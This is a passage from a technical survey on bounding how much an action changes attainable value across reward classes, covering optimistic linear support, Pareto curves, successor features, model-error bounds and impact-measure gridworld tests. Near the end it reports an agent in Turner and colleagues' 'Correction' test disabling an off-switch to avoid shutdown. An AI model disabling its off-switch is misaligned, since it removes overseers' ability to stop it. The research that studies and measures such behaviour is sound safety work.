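The simplest way to choose queries is to fix a grid of weight vectors in advance. Its error depends on the size of the achievable sets. Let g(w) = h_K(w) − h_L(w), and let M be the largest distance between a point of K and a point of L. For two weight vectors w and w′, let z be the best point of K under w and y the best point of L under w′. Since z may not be the best point of K under w′, and y may not be the best point of L under w,

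g(w) − g(w′) ≤ (w − w′)·(z − y) ≤ M‖w − w′‖_*.

If every allowed weight vector is within η of some grid point, the worst-case change is at most the largest change on the grid plus Mη.

In the workshop example, M is 4, the distance between the store and the charging room. For weights in a box, only vectors with at least one entry of −1 or 1 matter, because scaling up a weight vector scales up the change. A grid with spacing 0.05 has 160 such vectors. Every vector that matters is within 0.025 of one of these grid vectors, so the error is at most 4 × 0.025 = 0.1. With ten features, the same spacing requires about 5 × 10^15 vectors. M also tends to grow with the number of features, and can reach d/(1 − γ) in ℓ1 distance if every feature lies between 0 and 1.

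*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves a bound of the same form for an agent that combines optimal policies learned for several weight vectors to act under a new one. The agent's value falls short of optimal by at most 2φ_max/(1 − γ) times the distance from the new vector to the nearest one used in training, where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector.

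Grids are more useful when there are only two or three features. Even with two features, the number of corners of an achievable set can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the MDP, but a grid approximates the distance without finding them all. Etessami and colleagues prove a related result for probabilities of success. An algorithm can find a set of achievable vectors, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε, such that every achievable vector is at most 1 + ε times the same vector in the set in every coordinate.

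### Convex coverage sets and optimistic linear support

Methods from multi-objective planning use the answers to earlier queries to choose the next one. Many aim to find a convex coverage set, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weight vector. If the weights can point in any direction, the feature totals of these policies include every corner of K, so K_in equals K. For every allowed weight vector, the best policy in an ε-convex coverage set comes within ε of the attainable value.

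*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that it is not obvious how a finite number of ordinary planning runs could cover all of the infinitely many weight vectors. Optimistic linear support, which Alegre and colleagues describe and extend, covers them with finitely many runs by planning for only certain weight vectors.

Let f(w) be the best value under w among the policies found so far. This function is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it divides the allowed weights into regions in which a single policy is best. Within a region, f is linear and the attainable value h_K is convex. The shortfall h_K − f is therefore convex and is largest at a corner of the region, a theorem that Alegre and colleagues credit to Cheng. The algorithm needs to query only these corners, called corner weights. If no query improves on f, the coverage set is complete. Otherwise,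 the new policy changes the regions and creates new corner weights.

For each corner weight w, the algorithm solves a small linear program to find the largest w·x consistent with all the inequalities from earlier queries. This optimistic value is h_{K_out}(w), so the possible improvement at w is the gap between the outer and inner sets in that direction. The algorithm queries the corner weights with the largest gaps first and stops when no gap exceeds ε, which leaves an ε-convex coverage set.

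The number of queries is at most proportional to the number of policies in the final set plus the number of its corner weights. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a related algorithm finishes, since there are at most |A|^|S| deterministic policies and the algorithm never queries the same corner weight twice. The proof does not show that the algorithm finishes quickly.

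The same argument gives an upper bound on losses without an outer set for L. The difference h_L − f is also convex within each region of f, so its largest value over the weight box, D(L, K_in), occurs at a corner weight of K_in. Querying L at those weights therefore gives the bound. In the workshop example, f(w) = max(0, 4w₂) and the two regions are the upper and lower halves of the box, so the corner weights are the four corners of the box plus (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The loss is 1 at (1, 0) and zero at the other five.

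Papers in this field usually assume that weights are non-negative and add up to 1. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* shows how to handle signed weights by adding a complement 1 − φ_i for each binary feature φ_i, so that a negative weight on a feature becomes a positive weight on its complement. This conversion changes the scale of the losses but not which of them are zero.

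The paper also gives an algorithm that finds every corner of an achievable set through planning queries. It takes the hull of the corners found so far and queries the outward direction of each side. If a returned point lies beyond that side, the algorithm adds the point and repeats the process with the new hull. If none does, the hull is complete. A query whose direction is perpendicular to a side may return any point on it, so the algorithm breaks ties by maximising the first feature, then the second, and so on, which ensures that every query returns a corner. The running time is polynomial in the size of the planning problem but may be exponential in the number of corners.

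A poor rule for choosing queries can stop the search too early. Alegre and colleagues tested a method by Zahavy and colleagues that queries the weight vector on which the best policy found so far has the lowest value. In one test, on a grid world called Deep Sea Treasure where a submarine trades treasure value against travel time, the method stopped adding policies once it had found an optimal policy for the weight vector with the lowest attainable value, even though its policies were still suboptimal for other weight vectors. A low value may only mean that no policy does well on that weight vector, whereas the gap between the outer and inner sets measures how much a query could still reveal.

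Optimistic linear support can also work with learned policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) combines it with deep reinforcement learning to produce a set of policies for operating a power grid. Any learned policy gives a valid point for the inner set if its feature totals are accurate. But a better policy may exist, so the learned policy's value does not give a valid half-space, and the upper bound is no longer guaranteed.

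### Pareto curves in model checking

Model checking means automatically verifying that a system meets its specification. When the system is an MDP, the specification may concern several quantities at once, such as the probability of finishing a job and the energy it uses. The Pareto curve contains the achievable combinations in which no quantity can improve without another getting worse. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) approximates this curve from inside and outside by repeated planning.

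For two objectives, the method starts with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and sorts the returned points along the curve. For each pair of neighbouring points, it finds the point p where the boundaries of their half-spaces cross. If p is farther from the inner set than a chosen tolerance, the method queries the weights that separate p from that set by the widest margin. It stops when every such p is within the tolerance.

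In the worked example, the first two queries return (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9), and the boundaries cross at (0.4, 0.9). The third query uses the weights (0.5, 0.5) and returns a value of 0.5. Both known points have this value under those weights, so no attainable point lies beyond the segment between them, and the curve is complete.

Forejt and colleagues added the method to PRISM, a widely used model checker, and measured how long it took to find Pareto curves with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

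| Model | States | Objectives | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 181,129 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Team formation | 907,993 | 2 | 6 | 12.7 |
| Team formation | 907,993 | 3 | 57 | 141.8 |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | 2 | 10 | 5,362 |

They also compared repeated planning with a single large linear program on a simpler problem, maximising one objective while keeping the other above a threshold. For a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, the linear program took 144 seconds and repeated planning took 0.87 seconds. For the version with 181,129 states, the linear program ran out of memory. The comparison matters for the worst-case change because the linear program for the distance from a point to K also has a variable for every state-action pair.

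The number of queries can be exponential in the worst case, but every two-objective model among these needed 11 or fewer. Adding a third objective to the team-formation model raised the number from 6 to 57. A Pareto curve also covers only part of what an impact measure needs, because it assumes a fixed good direction for each objective, and signed weights require the whole boundary of both sets.

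### The nearest achievable point

When the linear program for the distance from a point to K is too large, methods from apprenticeship learning can find the distance by planning queries alone. Abbeel and Ng look for a policy whose feature expectations match those of an expert. If a point z of L takes the place of the expert's feature expectations, their max-margin method searches for the point of K nearest to z in Euclidean distance:

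1. Find the point y nearest to z in the hull of the points of K found so far.
2. Let w be the vector of length 1 that points from y to z.
3. Query K with weights w and add the returned point to the hull.

Each round gives bounds on both sides:

w·z − h_K(w) ≤ dist(z, K) ≤ ‖z − y‖.

If the query finds nothing better than y under w, the two bounds are equal and y is the nearest point of K. Otherwise, the query returns a new point.

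In the corridor, let z = (10, 0), the totals of a robot that always waits, and let K be the set after unloading. Suppose the search starts from (1, 1), the robot's totals if it leaves the pallet where it is. The direction from (1, 1) to z is (9, −1), and a query in this direction returns (5.5, 1), which gives a lower bound of 4.58. The nearest point to z in the hull is now (5.5, 1), at distance 4.61. A second query, in the direction from there to z, (4.5, −1), returns (5.5, 1) again, so 4.61 is the exact distance.

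Step 1 requires a quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng's projection method avoids it by keeping a single current point. After each query, it draws a line through the current point and the newly returned one, and moves to the point on the line closest to z. For k features with values between 0 and 1, they prove that both methods come within ε of the expert after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

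queries. In tests on a grid of 128 × 128 cells with 64 features, the two methods converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead.

This bound assumes that the expert's feature expectations are achievable, so that the distance can shrink to zero. The action under evaluation may have put z out of reach, in which case the projection method can select a point that no policy can achieve. In the corridor after unloading, for example, the line through (1, 1) and (5.5, 1) passes closest to z at (10, 1), which is unachievable. To avoid this, the method can stay on the segment between the two points, which here ends at (5.5, 1), and stop when the lower and upper bounds are close. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a convex function over a convex set, and it needs at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) queries.

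Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the same task as a game. One player chooses weights for the features, and the other responds with the best policy for those weights. After each round, the algorithm updates the weights, and features on which the policy did badly compared with the expert gain influence relative to the others. The final answer is an even mixture of all the policies. With exact planning and exact feature totals, it is enough to play

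T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) rounds, where ε′ = ε/3.

This bound depends on the number of features, k, only through ln k. Increasing k from 10 to 1,000 multiplies ln k by 3 and the factor k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound by 300.

Syed and Schapire's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, but they show how to include signed weights, by listing each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, and adding a feature that is always zero. The weights then cover the ℓ1 ball, and the game finds the ℓ∞ distance from z to K. For 64 original features and an error of one tenth of the largest possible feature total, the bound is about 20,000 queries. This is a lot for one point, but the bound doesn't grow with the number of corners of K.

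Model checking also has methods for this task. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) credits Robinson and Su with a multi-agent planning method that finds the achievable point nearest to a target. All of these methods start from a given z, so they do not find the point of L farthest from K, which is the hard part of the problem.

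### A benchmark with up to ten failure types

In October 2026, Bao and colleagues tested how the choice of error unit affects the work needed to prove that all possible failure probabilities lie inside a known safe region S. Their algorithm starts with an outer set U that contains all these probabilities. In each round, it finds the corner of U farthest from S, queries a direction that points out of S near that corner, and uses the answer to shrink U. It reports "safe" once U lies inside S, and "unsafe" if a query finds a policy whose failure probabilities lie outside S.

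The error unit determines what "farthest" means. The Euclidean rule uses the Euclidean ball, the largest-coordinate rule uses the unit cube, and the gauge rule uses S itself. Bao and colleagues also tested two sandwich methods, which refine inner and outer approximations of the achievable set without using S to choose queries.

They built 24 cases, since they knew of no benchmark for the task. The cases come from three families of models (a grid world, a robot mission and a communication network), with 4, 6, 8 or 10 kinds of failure. Each model has one safe region that should hold and one that should fail. Every method used the same planner and could make at most 50 queries per case.

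| Rule | Safe cases decided (of 12) | Queries | Seconds | Unsafe cases decided (of 12) | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | 12 | 78 | 105 | 12 | 24 | 35 |
| Euclidean | 10 | 247 | 3,317 | 12 | 58 | 89 |
| Largest coordinate | 9 | 284 | 894 | 12 | 58 | 63 |
| Sandwich, fixed error | 5 | 441 | 4,881 | 9 | 209 | 1,950 |
| Sandwich, proportional error | 9 | 312 | 4,161 | 9 | 190 | 1,896 |

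Unsafe cases were easier because finding a single policy outside S is enough to decide them. Among the safe cases, the two rules differed most on the communication network. As the number of failure types rose from 4 to 10, the gauge rule needed 5, 7, 9 and 12 queries. The Euclidean rule needed 9, 25 and 46, then ran out of queries at 10 failure types.

Choosing queries took most of the running time. On the safe cases, it took 3,045 of the Euclidean rule's 3,317 seconds, or about 12 seconds per query, compared with half a second for the gauge rule. Bao and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean rule is slower because it projects numerically onto S, while the gauge rule uses a simple one-dimensional search. All the rules also list the corners of an outer set, and this step sometimes failed. The largest-coordinate rule left three safe cases undecided, one of which ended when this step failed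 before all 50 queries had been used.

These times do not carry over directly to impact measures, which compare two unknown sets, usually with signed weights. The benchmark checks whether one unknown set lies inside S, which is known and has a simple formula, and all weights are non-negative. Measuring error relative to S also works well in the benchmark because the choice of error unit does not change whether the answer is safe or unsafe. A limit on the worst-case change is defined by a particular distance, so the final check has to use that distance, although the rule for choosing queries can use another.

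The idea of concentrating on the places where a violation is still possible does carry over. Suppose a designer wants to know whether any goal loses more than ε. Let x be the corner of L_out farthest from K_in, let q be the point of K_in nearest to x, and let r be the distance between them. If r ≤ ε, the action is safe. Otherwise, there is a weight vector w of size 1 with w·(x − q) = r under which q is the best point of K_in. Querying both L and K with w has at least one of three results:

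- If h_L(w) < w·x, the new half-space cuts x off from L_out.
- If h_K(w) > w·q, the query returns a new point to add to K_in.
- If neither is true, then h_L(w) − h_K(w) ≥ r > ε, so the goal with weights w loses more than the limit allows.

Every round therefore improves one of the sets or proves a violation. In the workshop example, after the four corner queries, x is (2, 2) and w is (1, 0). The query cuts x off. If the limit is 0.5, the next x can be (1, 1), again with w = (1, 0). Neither set changes, so the tool goal violates the limit. If the limit is 1, the algorithm stops and certifies that the action is safe. Each round uses ordinary planning queries, but finding x still requires listing the corners of L_out.

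## Estimating achievable sets with successor features

The algorithms above call a planner for every weight vector and again for every action they evaluate. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience, offers a way to reuse earlier work. For each policy it has learned, the agent stores a prediction of the feature totals that follow from any state and action. It can then evaluate those policies for a new weight vector using only dot products. However, the stored predictions cover only some of the policies the agent could follow, and a bound on the worst-case change has to cover all of them.

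### Successor features

The successor features of a policy π are its feature expectations when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and follows π from then on:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced them as an extension of Dayan's successor representation, which predicts discounted visits to each state. They satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the total from now on to the total from the next step on:

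ψ^π(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) ψ^π(s′,π(s′)).

Successor features satisfy the usual equation for the value of a policy, with a feature vector in place of the reward, so any method that learns values can also learn them. The value of π under weights w is w·ψ^π(s,a).

In the corridor, take the policy that waits when the corridor is clear and shifts the pallet when it is blocked. Its feature totals are (10, 0) from the clear state and (5, 0) from the blocked state. The Bellman equation gives

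ψ(clear, unload) = (1, 1) + 0.9 × (5, 0) = (5.5, 1),

ψ(clear, wait) = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (10, 0).

The first vector is a corner of K and the second is a corner of L. So one stored policy gives one point of the achievable set for each action the agent might evaluate.

### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose the agent has stored several policies and receives a new weight vector w. Under generalised policy improvement (GPI), the agent computes w·ψ^π(s,a) for every action and every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest result. It repeats this in each state, so it can switch between policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

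GPI can do much better than the policies it draws on. Suppose the robot has stored two policies, "always wait" (even when the corridor is blocked) and "unload whenever possible and shift in between". Under weights (1, 0), these earn 0 and 0.91 from the blocked state. Shifting once from there and then following "always wait" is worth 1, more than any other option, so GPI selects shift. The combined policy shifts the pallet until the corridor is clear and then waits, which keeps it clear and earns 5, the attainable value.

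But the theorem compares GPI only with the stored policies. It gives a lower bound on attainable value, and the best policy may achieve far more. Suppose the workshop in the hallway example lies beyond a landing, where the agent must choose between the workshop and the store. The agent has stored two policies, one that goes straight to the store and one that goes straight to the charging room. Both would turn into the store if they reached the landing.

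Under weights (1, 0.1), the charging room is worth 0.4 per step and the workshop 1.2, or 1.08 after discounting for the extra step. GPI considers only one free action before a stored policy takes over, so it values the landing at 0 and picks the charging room. GPI therefore earns 0.4 whether or not the workshop is locked. The two lower bounds are equal, so the estimated loss is 0, but the true loss is 0.68.

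The difference between the two lower bounds can also overstate the loss if the stored policies suit the situation after the no-op but not the one after the action. Certifying that the loss is small requires an upper bound on h_L and a lower bound on h_K, as in the sandwich bounds above.

When each stored policy is optimal for its own weight vector, the earlier bound for combined policies, originally from Barreto and colleagues, also gives an upper limit on attainable value. The shortfall it allows grows with the distance from w to the nearest of those weight vectors, and errors of up to ε in the stored values add 2ε/(1 − γ). In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1 give a possible shortfall of 4.8, which is more than the entire loss of 4.5 for the goal of keeping the corridor clear. The theorem also holds only if the stored policies are exactly optimal, which researchers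 normally cannot confirm from a training run.

### A Bellman update on whole sets

Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, avoid the dependence on a list of policies by applying the Bellman equation to all policies at once. Their general version also covers agents that cannot observe the state directly. For an MDP, it reduces to an equation for the achievable set Φ(s) of each state:

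Φ(s) = conv ⋃_a [φ(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) Φ(s′)].

The bracketed term is the achievable set after action a, which is K when a is the action under evaluation and L when a is the no-op. The union combines these sets over all first actions, and the convex hull (conv) adds the policies that choose their first action at random. Solving this equation therefore gives K and L for every state and action.

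We can solve it by starting with the single point (0, 0) in every state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After n rounds, the sets contain the feature totals the agent can collect in n steps. In the corridor, the corners are as follows.

| Round | Clear | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1.9, 0), (1.9, 0.9), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (0.1, 0.1) |
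| Limit | (10, 0), (1.82, 1.82), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (5, 0), (0.91, 0.91) |

In round 2, waiting in the clear state earns (1, 0) and leaves the corridor clear. Adding 0.9 times the round 1 segment gives the segment from (1.9, 0) to (1.9, 0.9). Unloading earns (1, 1) and leads to the blocked state, whose set is still a single point at the origin, so it gives the point (1, 1). The hull of the segment and this point is a triangle.

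In the blocked state, waiting gives (0, 0). Shifting gives 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 times the clear segment plus 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 times the origin. This sum is the segment from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.1).

The update leaves the sets in the last row unchanged. In the clear state, waiting gives the earlier triangle L, unloading gives K, and the hull of L and K is the triangle in the table.

Brantley and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction, which means it multiplies the Hausdorff distance between any two candidate solutions by at most γ. Suppose two candidates differ by at most δ in every state. Each point in a probability-weighted sum of the first candidate's sets has a counterpart within δ in the second candidate's sum. Multiplying by γ reduces the gap to γδ, adding φ(s,a) to both points leaves it unchanged, and a mixture of points stays within γδ of the same mixture of their counterparts.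 So there is exactly one solution, and the iteration converges to it. In the corridor, the ℓ1 error starts at 10 and falls below 0.01 within 66 rounds.

The contraction also gives a stopping rule. If one more exact update would move the sets by at most ε, the current sets are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The sets for particular actions are then within γε/(1 − γ) of K and L, so by the triangle inequality the computed worst-case change is wrong by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.018. It holds for all policies and all weight vectors in the dual ball at once, provided the transition probabilities are correct.

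### Approximating the sets

The exact sets soon become too complicated to store. Brantley and colleagues note that the sets' description can grow faster than exponentially with the number of rounds. Their program therefore fixes a list of random directions and, after each update, keeps only the farthest point in each direction. It can find these points without building the full sets, because the farthest point of a sum of sets in a given direction is the sum of each set's farthest point in that direction.

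This shortcut can break the contraction. In the corridor, (10, 0) and (1.82, 1.82) are equally far in the direction (2, 9), so a tiny numerical change can determine which one the program keeps, even though the two points are 10 apart in ℓ1 distance.

Brantley and colleagues fix the method for problems in which the agent can always stop safely. They start with the policy that stops at once and replace a stored point only when the new one is better in its direction. Every stored point is then achievable, and the sets grow towards a limit inside the exact sets. By itself, this limit again gives only lower bounds on attainable value. Upper bounds also require finding how far an exact update would move the limit and applying the stopping rule.

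They tested the program with γ = 0.9 on two tasks. One was mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley, with a 12 × 12 mesh of states and nine features. The other was an 18 × 18 grid whose features are the agent's coordinates. In a noisy version of the grid, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05 and misread its position with the same probability. The program kept points in 50, 100 or 175 directions.

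They measured the error in a given direction by comparing how far the stored sets and their updates extended in that direction. They took the largest error among the directions tried in each of 25 runs, then averaged over the runs. In new random directions, the error levelled off above zero. Storing more points reduced it, while more features or a less observable state increased it. They conclude that the number of stored points is the tightest limit on scaling, and that the program does not scale to large, unknown environments. The measurements understate the ε that the stopping rule needs, since the worst of a sample of directions may be far from the worst of all directions.

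### A small set of sufficient behaviours

A complete coverage set also solves the problem of missing policies, but its size often grows exponentially with the number of features. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of policies the agent has to store. An option keyboard is a version of GPI in which a second learned policy, the meta-policy, chooses new weights in each state. A few stored policies can then produce many behaviours. For example, an agent pursuing a fixed goal can act for a while as if it cared only about speed and then as if it cared only about its lane.

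Their algorithm trains the meta-policy on its stored policies, then examines the corner weights, where a coverage set can have its largest shortfall. If some action would still improve on the trained meta-policy at one of these weights, the stored policies cannot express the optimal behaviour, and the algorithm trains a new policy for that weight. It stops when no such weights remain. Alegre and colleagues prove that the final collection is no larger than the smallest coverage set, and that the keyboard built on it is optimal for every non-negative weight vector whose entries sum to 1.

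The theorem covers every goal in that class but assumes that every training run finds the true optimum. The reported experimental results are average returns over test goals, with 15 random seeds. On Minecart, a mining task with three features, the method came close to the best return with two or three stored policies. In another test, a robot arm moved a block, with 2, 4, 6 or 8 targets and one feature for the block's distance from each target. The method's lead over the 2022 coverage-set method grew with the number of targets, although it used half of its interactions to train the meta-policy.

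An agent can have a high average across goals and still do badly on one of them. The coverage set also concerns totals from the agent's usual starting states, whereas an impact measure requires totals from the states the action leads to.

### Learned features and rewards outside their span

Sometimes the features come from data. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asks which d features give the best results on rewards that are nonlinear in them. The agent approximates the true reward by the nearest weighted sum of features and acts on that approximation. Ollivier averages the agent's return over three kinds of random reward: independent Gaussian noise on every state-action pair, a single random goal, and rewards of random size at scattered places.

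The same features are best for all three. They are the rewards for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. In a deterministic environment with γ near 1, these are patterns that vary slowly over long distances. They are the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues, where Δ = I − γP, P is the transition matrix of a reference policy, and the star denotes the adjoint, which corresponds to reversing time. With γ near 0, the best features instead capture fine differences between actions in the same state.

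Ollivier derives this for agents that receive a large penalty T for departing from the reference policy, with an error of order 1/T², and gives no algorithm for learning the features. The result also averages over random rewards, so slowly varying features may still be useless for a goal that depends on a single vase.

He also shows that, for Gaussian rewards, the average squared error of the approximation is |S||A| − d for any choice of d independent features. With 400 state-action pairs and ten features, 97.5% of the reward's average squared size lies outside the span of the features. A designer who wants to cover such rewards would have to rely almost entirely on the error term for missing features.

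Experiments with learned features also measure averages. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to learn features and successor features together on simulated walking robots with up to five objectives. When the agent was trained on only the single-objective goals and the equal mixture, its scores fell only slightly, while those of two leading competing methods dropped noticeably. The experiments measured both the average return over uniformly drawn preferences and the volume of outcomes the policies cover, but an agent can do well on both measures and still fail on a rare preference.

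### Errors in the transition model

So far, the set update has used the true transition probabilities. If the agent estimates them from data instead, it computes the sets of a slightly different environment. Let ε_T be the largest ℓ1 distance between the true and estimated next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds how much this error can change the value of any policy.

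Their proof follows the probability on which the true environment and the model agree. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of this overlap survives, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t is left after t steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values can differ by at most the discounted sum of what has been lost:

β = Σ_t γ^t [1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^t] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The original simulation lemma bounds the error by γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²), because it counts a new error at every step even after the two processes have separated. With γ = 0.996 and ε_T = 0.02, this bound is 622, although no value can exceed 250. The new bound is 178.

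No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose an agent can stay forever in a state with reward 1, but in the model it has probability ε_T/2 at each step of moving to a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. The values of staying in the real environment and in the model differ by exactly β. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that further progress has to come from how the model learns rather than from a sharper analysis.

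Because β bounds the model's error in the value of every policy, it also bounds the error in attainable value. The best policy in the true environment earns at most β less in the model, so the model's attainable value is at most β too low. Swapping the two environments shows that it is at most β too high. The same argument works for policies with a fixed first action. A change in attainable value is a difference of two such values, so its error is at most 2β.

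For a linear class, let r be the most that w·φ(s,a) can vary over states and actions for any allowed w. Shifting and rescaling the rewards gives

|D − D̂| ≤ 2rβ,

where D is the true worst-case change and D̂ is the one computed from the model.

In the corridor, suppose the model's probability of shifting the pallet is 1/9 and the true probability is 1/10. Then ε_T/2 is 1/90 and β is 0.91. With each weight between −1 and 1, r is 2, because unloading with weights (1, 1) earns 2 and shifting earns 0. The model gives a worst-case change of 5.5. The true value is 5.74, but the bound allows it to be as high as 9.1. A designer who knew only ε_T therefore could not certify that the action stays within a limit of 6, although it does.

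The bound also requires the model to be accurate for every state and action. If the data never include some action in some state, ε_T could be as large as 2, and β then rises to 1/(1 − γ) − 1, the total discount weight of every step after the first. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the lemma, which separates the model's error from the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data. This version gives a tighter bound for policies similar to the one that collected the data, but a worst-case measure must also cover policies unlike any in the data.

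*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends GPI to tasks that differ in transitions as well as rewards. It writes the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known features, so one network can make predictions for many environments. Its bound on GPI's shortfall includes a mismatch κ, which limits the ℓ1 distance between the old and new next-state probabilities, and part of the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9, features and weights of length 1, a stored policy for exactly the right goal and κ = 0.01 throughout, the bound is 20. Values in this case lie between −10 and 10, so the shortfall can't exceed 20 even without the bound.

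One test of the method used a 3 × 4 grid in which moves sometimes slip sideways. After training on four environments, the agent faced 620 combinations of slip probability and step cost, and received the correct weights for each. On average, it chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for a method without transition weights. Its mean error in value was 0.063, compared with 0.131 for the other method.

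A version trained with a single step cost had the largest value error, 0.263, but chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states. Good decisions are therefore poor evidence that the value estimates are accurate enough to use in an impact measure, which depends on the values themselves.

### Sampling error for one policy

An agent can also learn a policy's successor features directly from experience, without a transition model. The error then comes from limited data about that one policy. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, analyses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts its predictions after every observed step. With H = 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps needed for an error of at most ε, with high probability, is about

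ϱH³/(μ_min ε²) + 𝔥,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here μ_min is the long-run share of time spent in the least visited state, and ϱ limits how much more likely an action can be under the evaluated policy than under the one that collects the data. The term 𝔥 is the longest expected time to get from one state to another when the process runs backwards. Peng proves a nearly matching lower bound and shows that the result covers successor features, with the number of features entering only through a logarithm.

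For γ = 0.9, μ_min = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a policy that collects its own data, the first term is ten million steps. For γ = 0.996, it is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ steps. More data can make this error arbitrarily small, but only for the policy being evaluated. In the landing example, even perfect predictions for both stored policies would not reveal the loss of 0.68. The bound 2rβ also covers policies that the agent has never tried.

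A limit on worst-case change needs a result that holds for every policy and every allowed weight vector.

| Result | Policies covered | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set update with stopping rule | All | All allowed weights |
| Model-error bound from Lobel and Parr | All | All allowed weights |
| GPI compared with stored policies | Stored ones only | Any weights |
| Optimality theorem of Alegre and colleagues | All, if training is exact | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 |
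| Feature theorem of Ollivier | Those near a reference policy | Average over random rewards |
| Grid tests of Nikulski and colleagues | The learned ones | Average over 620 settings |
| Sampling bound from Peng | One fixed policy | Any weights |

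## Experiments with sampled rewards, and what a sample can miss

In the best-known experiments on impact measures, the agent learns attainable values for a few randomly sampled goals rather than a whole class. It is penalized for changing those values, then placed in situations where the quickest route to its reward does damage. The agents usually avoided the damage, often with surprisingly few goals. A small sample can still miss a large loss completely, and a short calculation for the locked workshop shows how often.

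### Five gridworld tests

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on five gridworlds, small maps on which the agent moves one cell at a time or waits. Each map tempts the agent into one mistake:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good, on the way to the goal.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces across the route.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode within two steps.
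- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then putting it back so that it breaks after all.
- Interference: blocking a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 for completing its task. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its score for the mistake, but the agent never saw this penalty.

By default, each trial used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. The agent learned their attainable values by trial and error, over 4,000 episodes of random moves and 2,000 in which it mostly followed its current policy. Turner and colleagues averaged its performance over 50 trials. This agent, which had no model of its environment, passed every test except Correction, where it disabled the off-switch because comparing one action with one step of waiting misses most of a delayed effect.

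They then gave the agent a perfect model, let it plan nine steps ahead, and changed one part of the design at a time.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
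| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

All the AUP agents in the table used the same kind of random rewards, and the model-based agents used the values that the model-free agent had learned. Their failures therefore came from the baseline, from ignoring gains or from looking only one step ahead, rather than from drawing too few rewards.

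Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough. They had to choose the penalty weight λ more carefully. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for it is exactly λ. With the default λ of 0.67, reaching the goal still gave a net reward of 0.33. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement incurred a large penalty.

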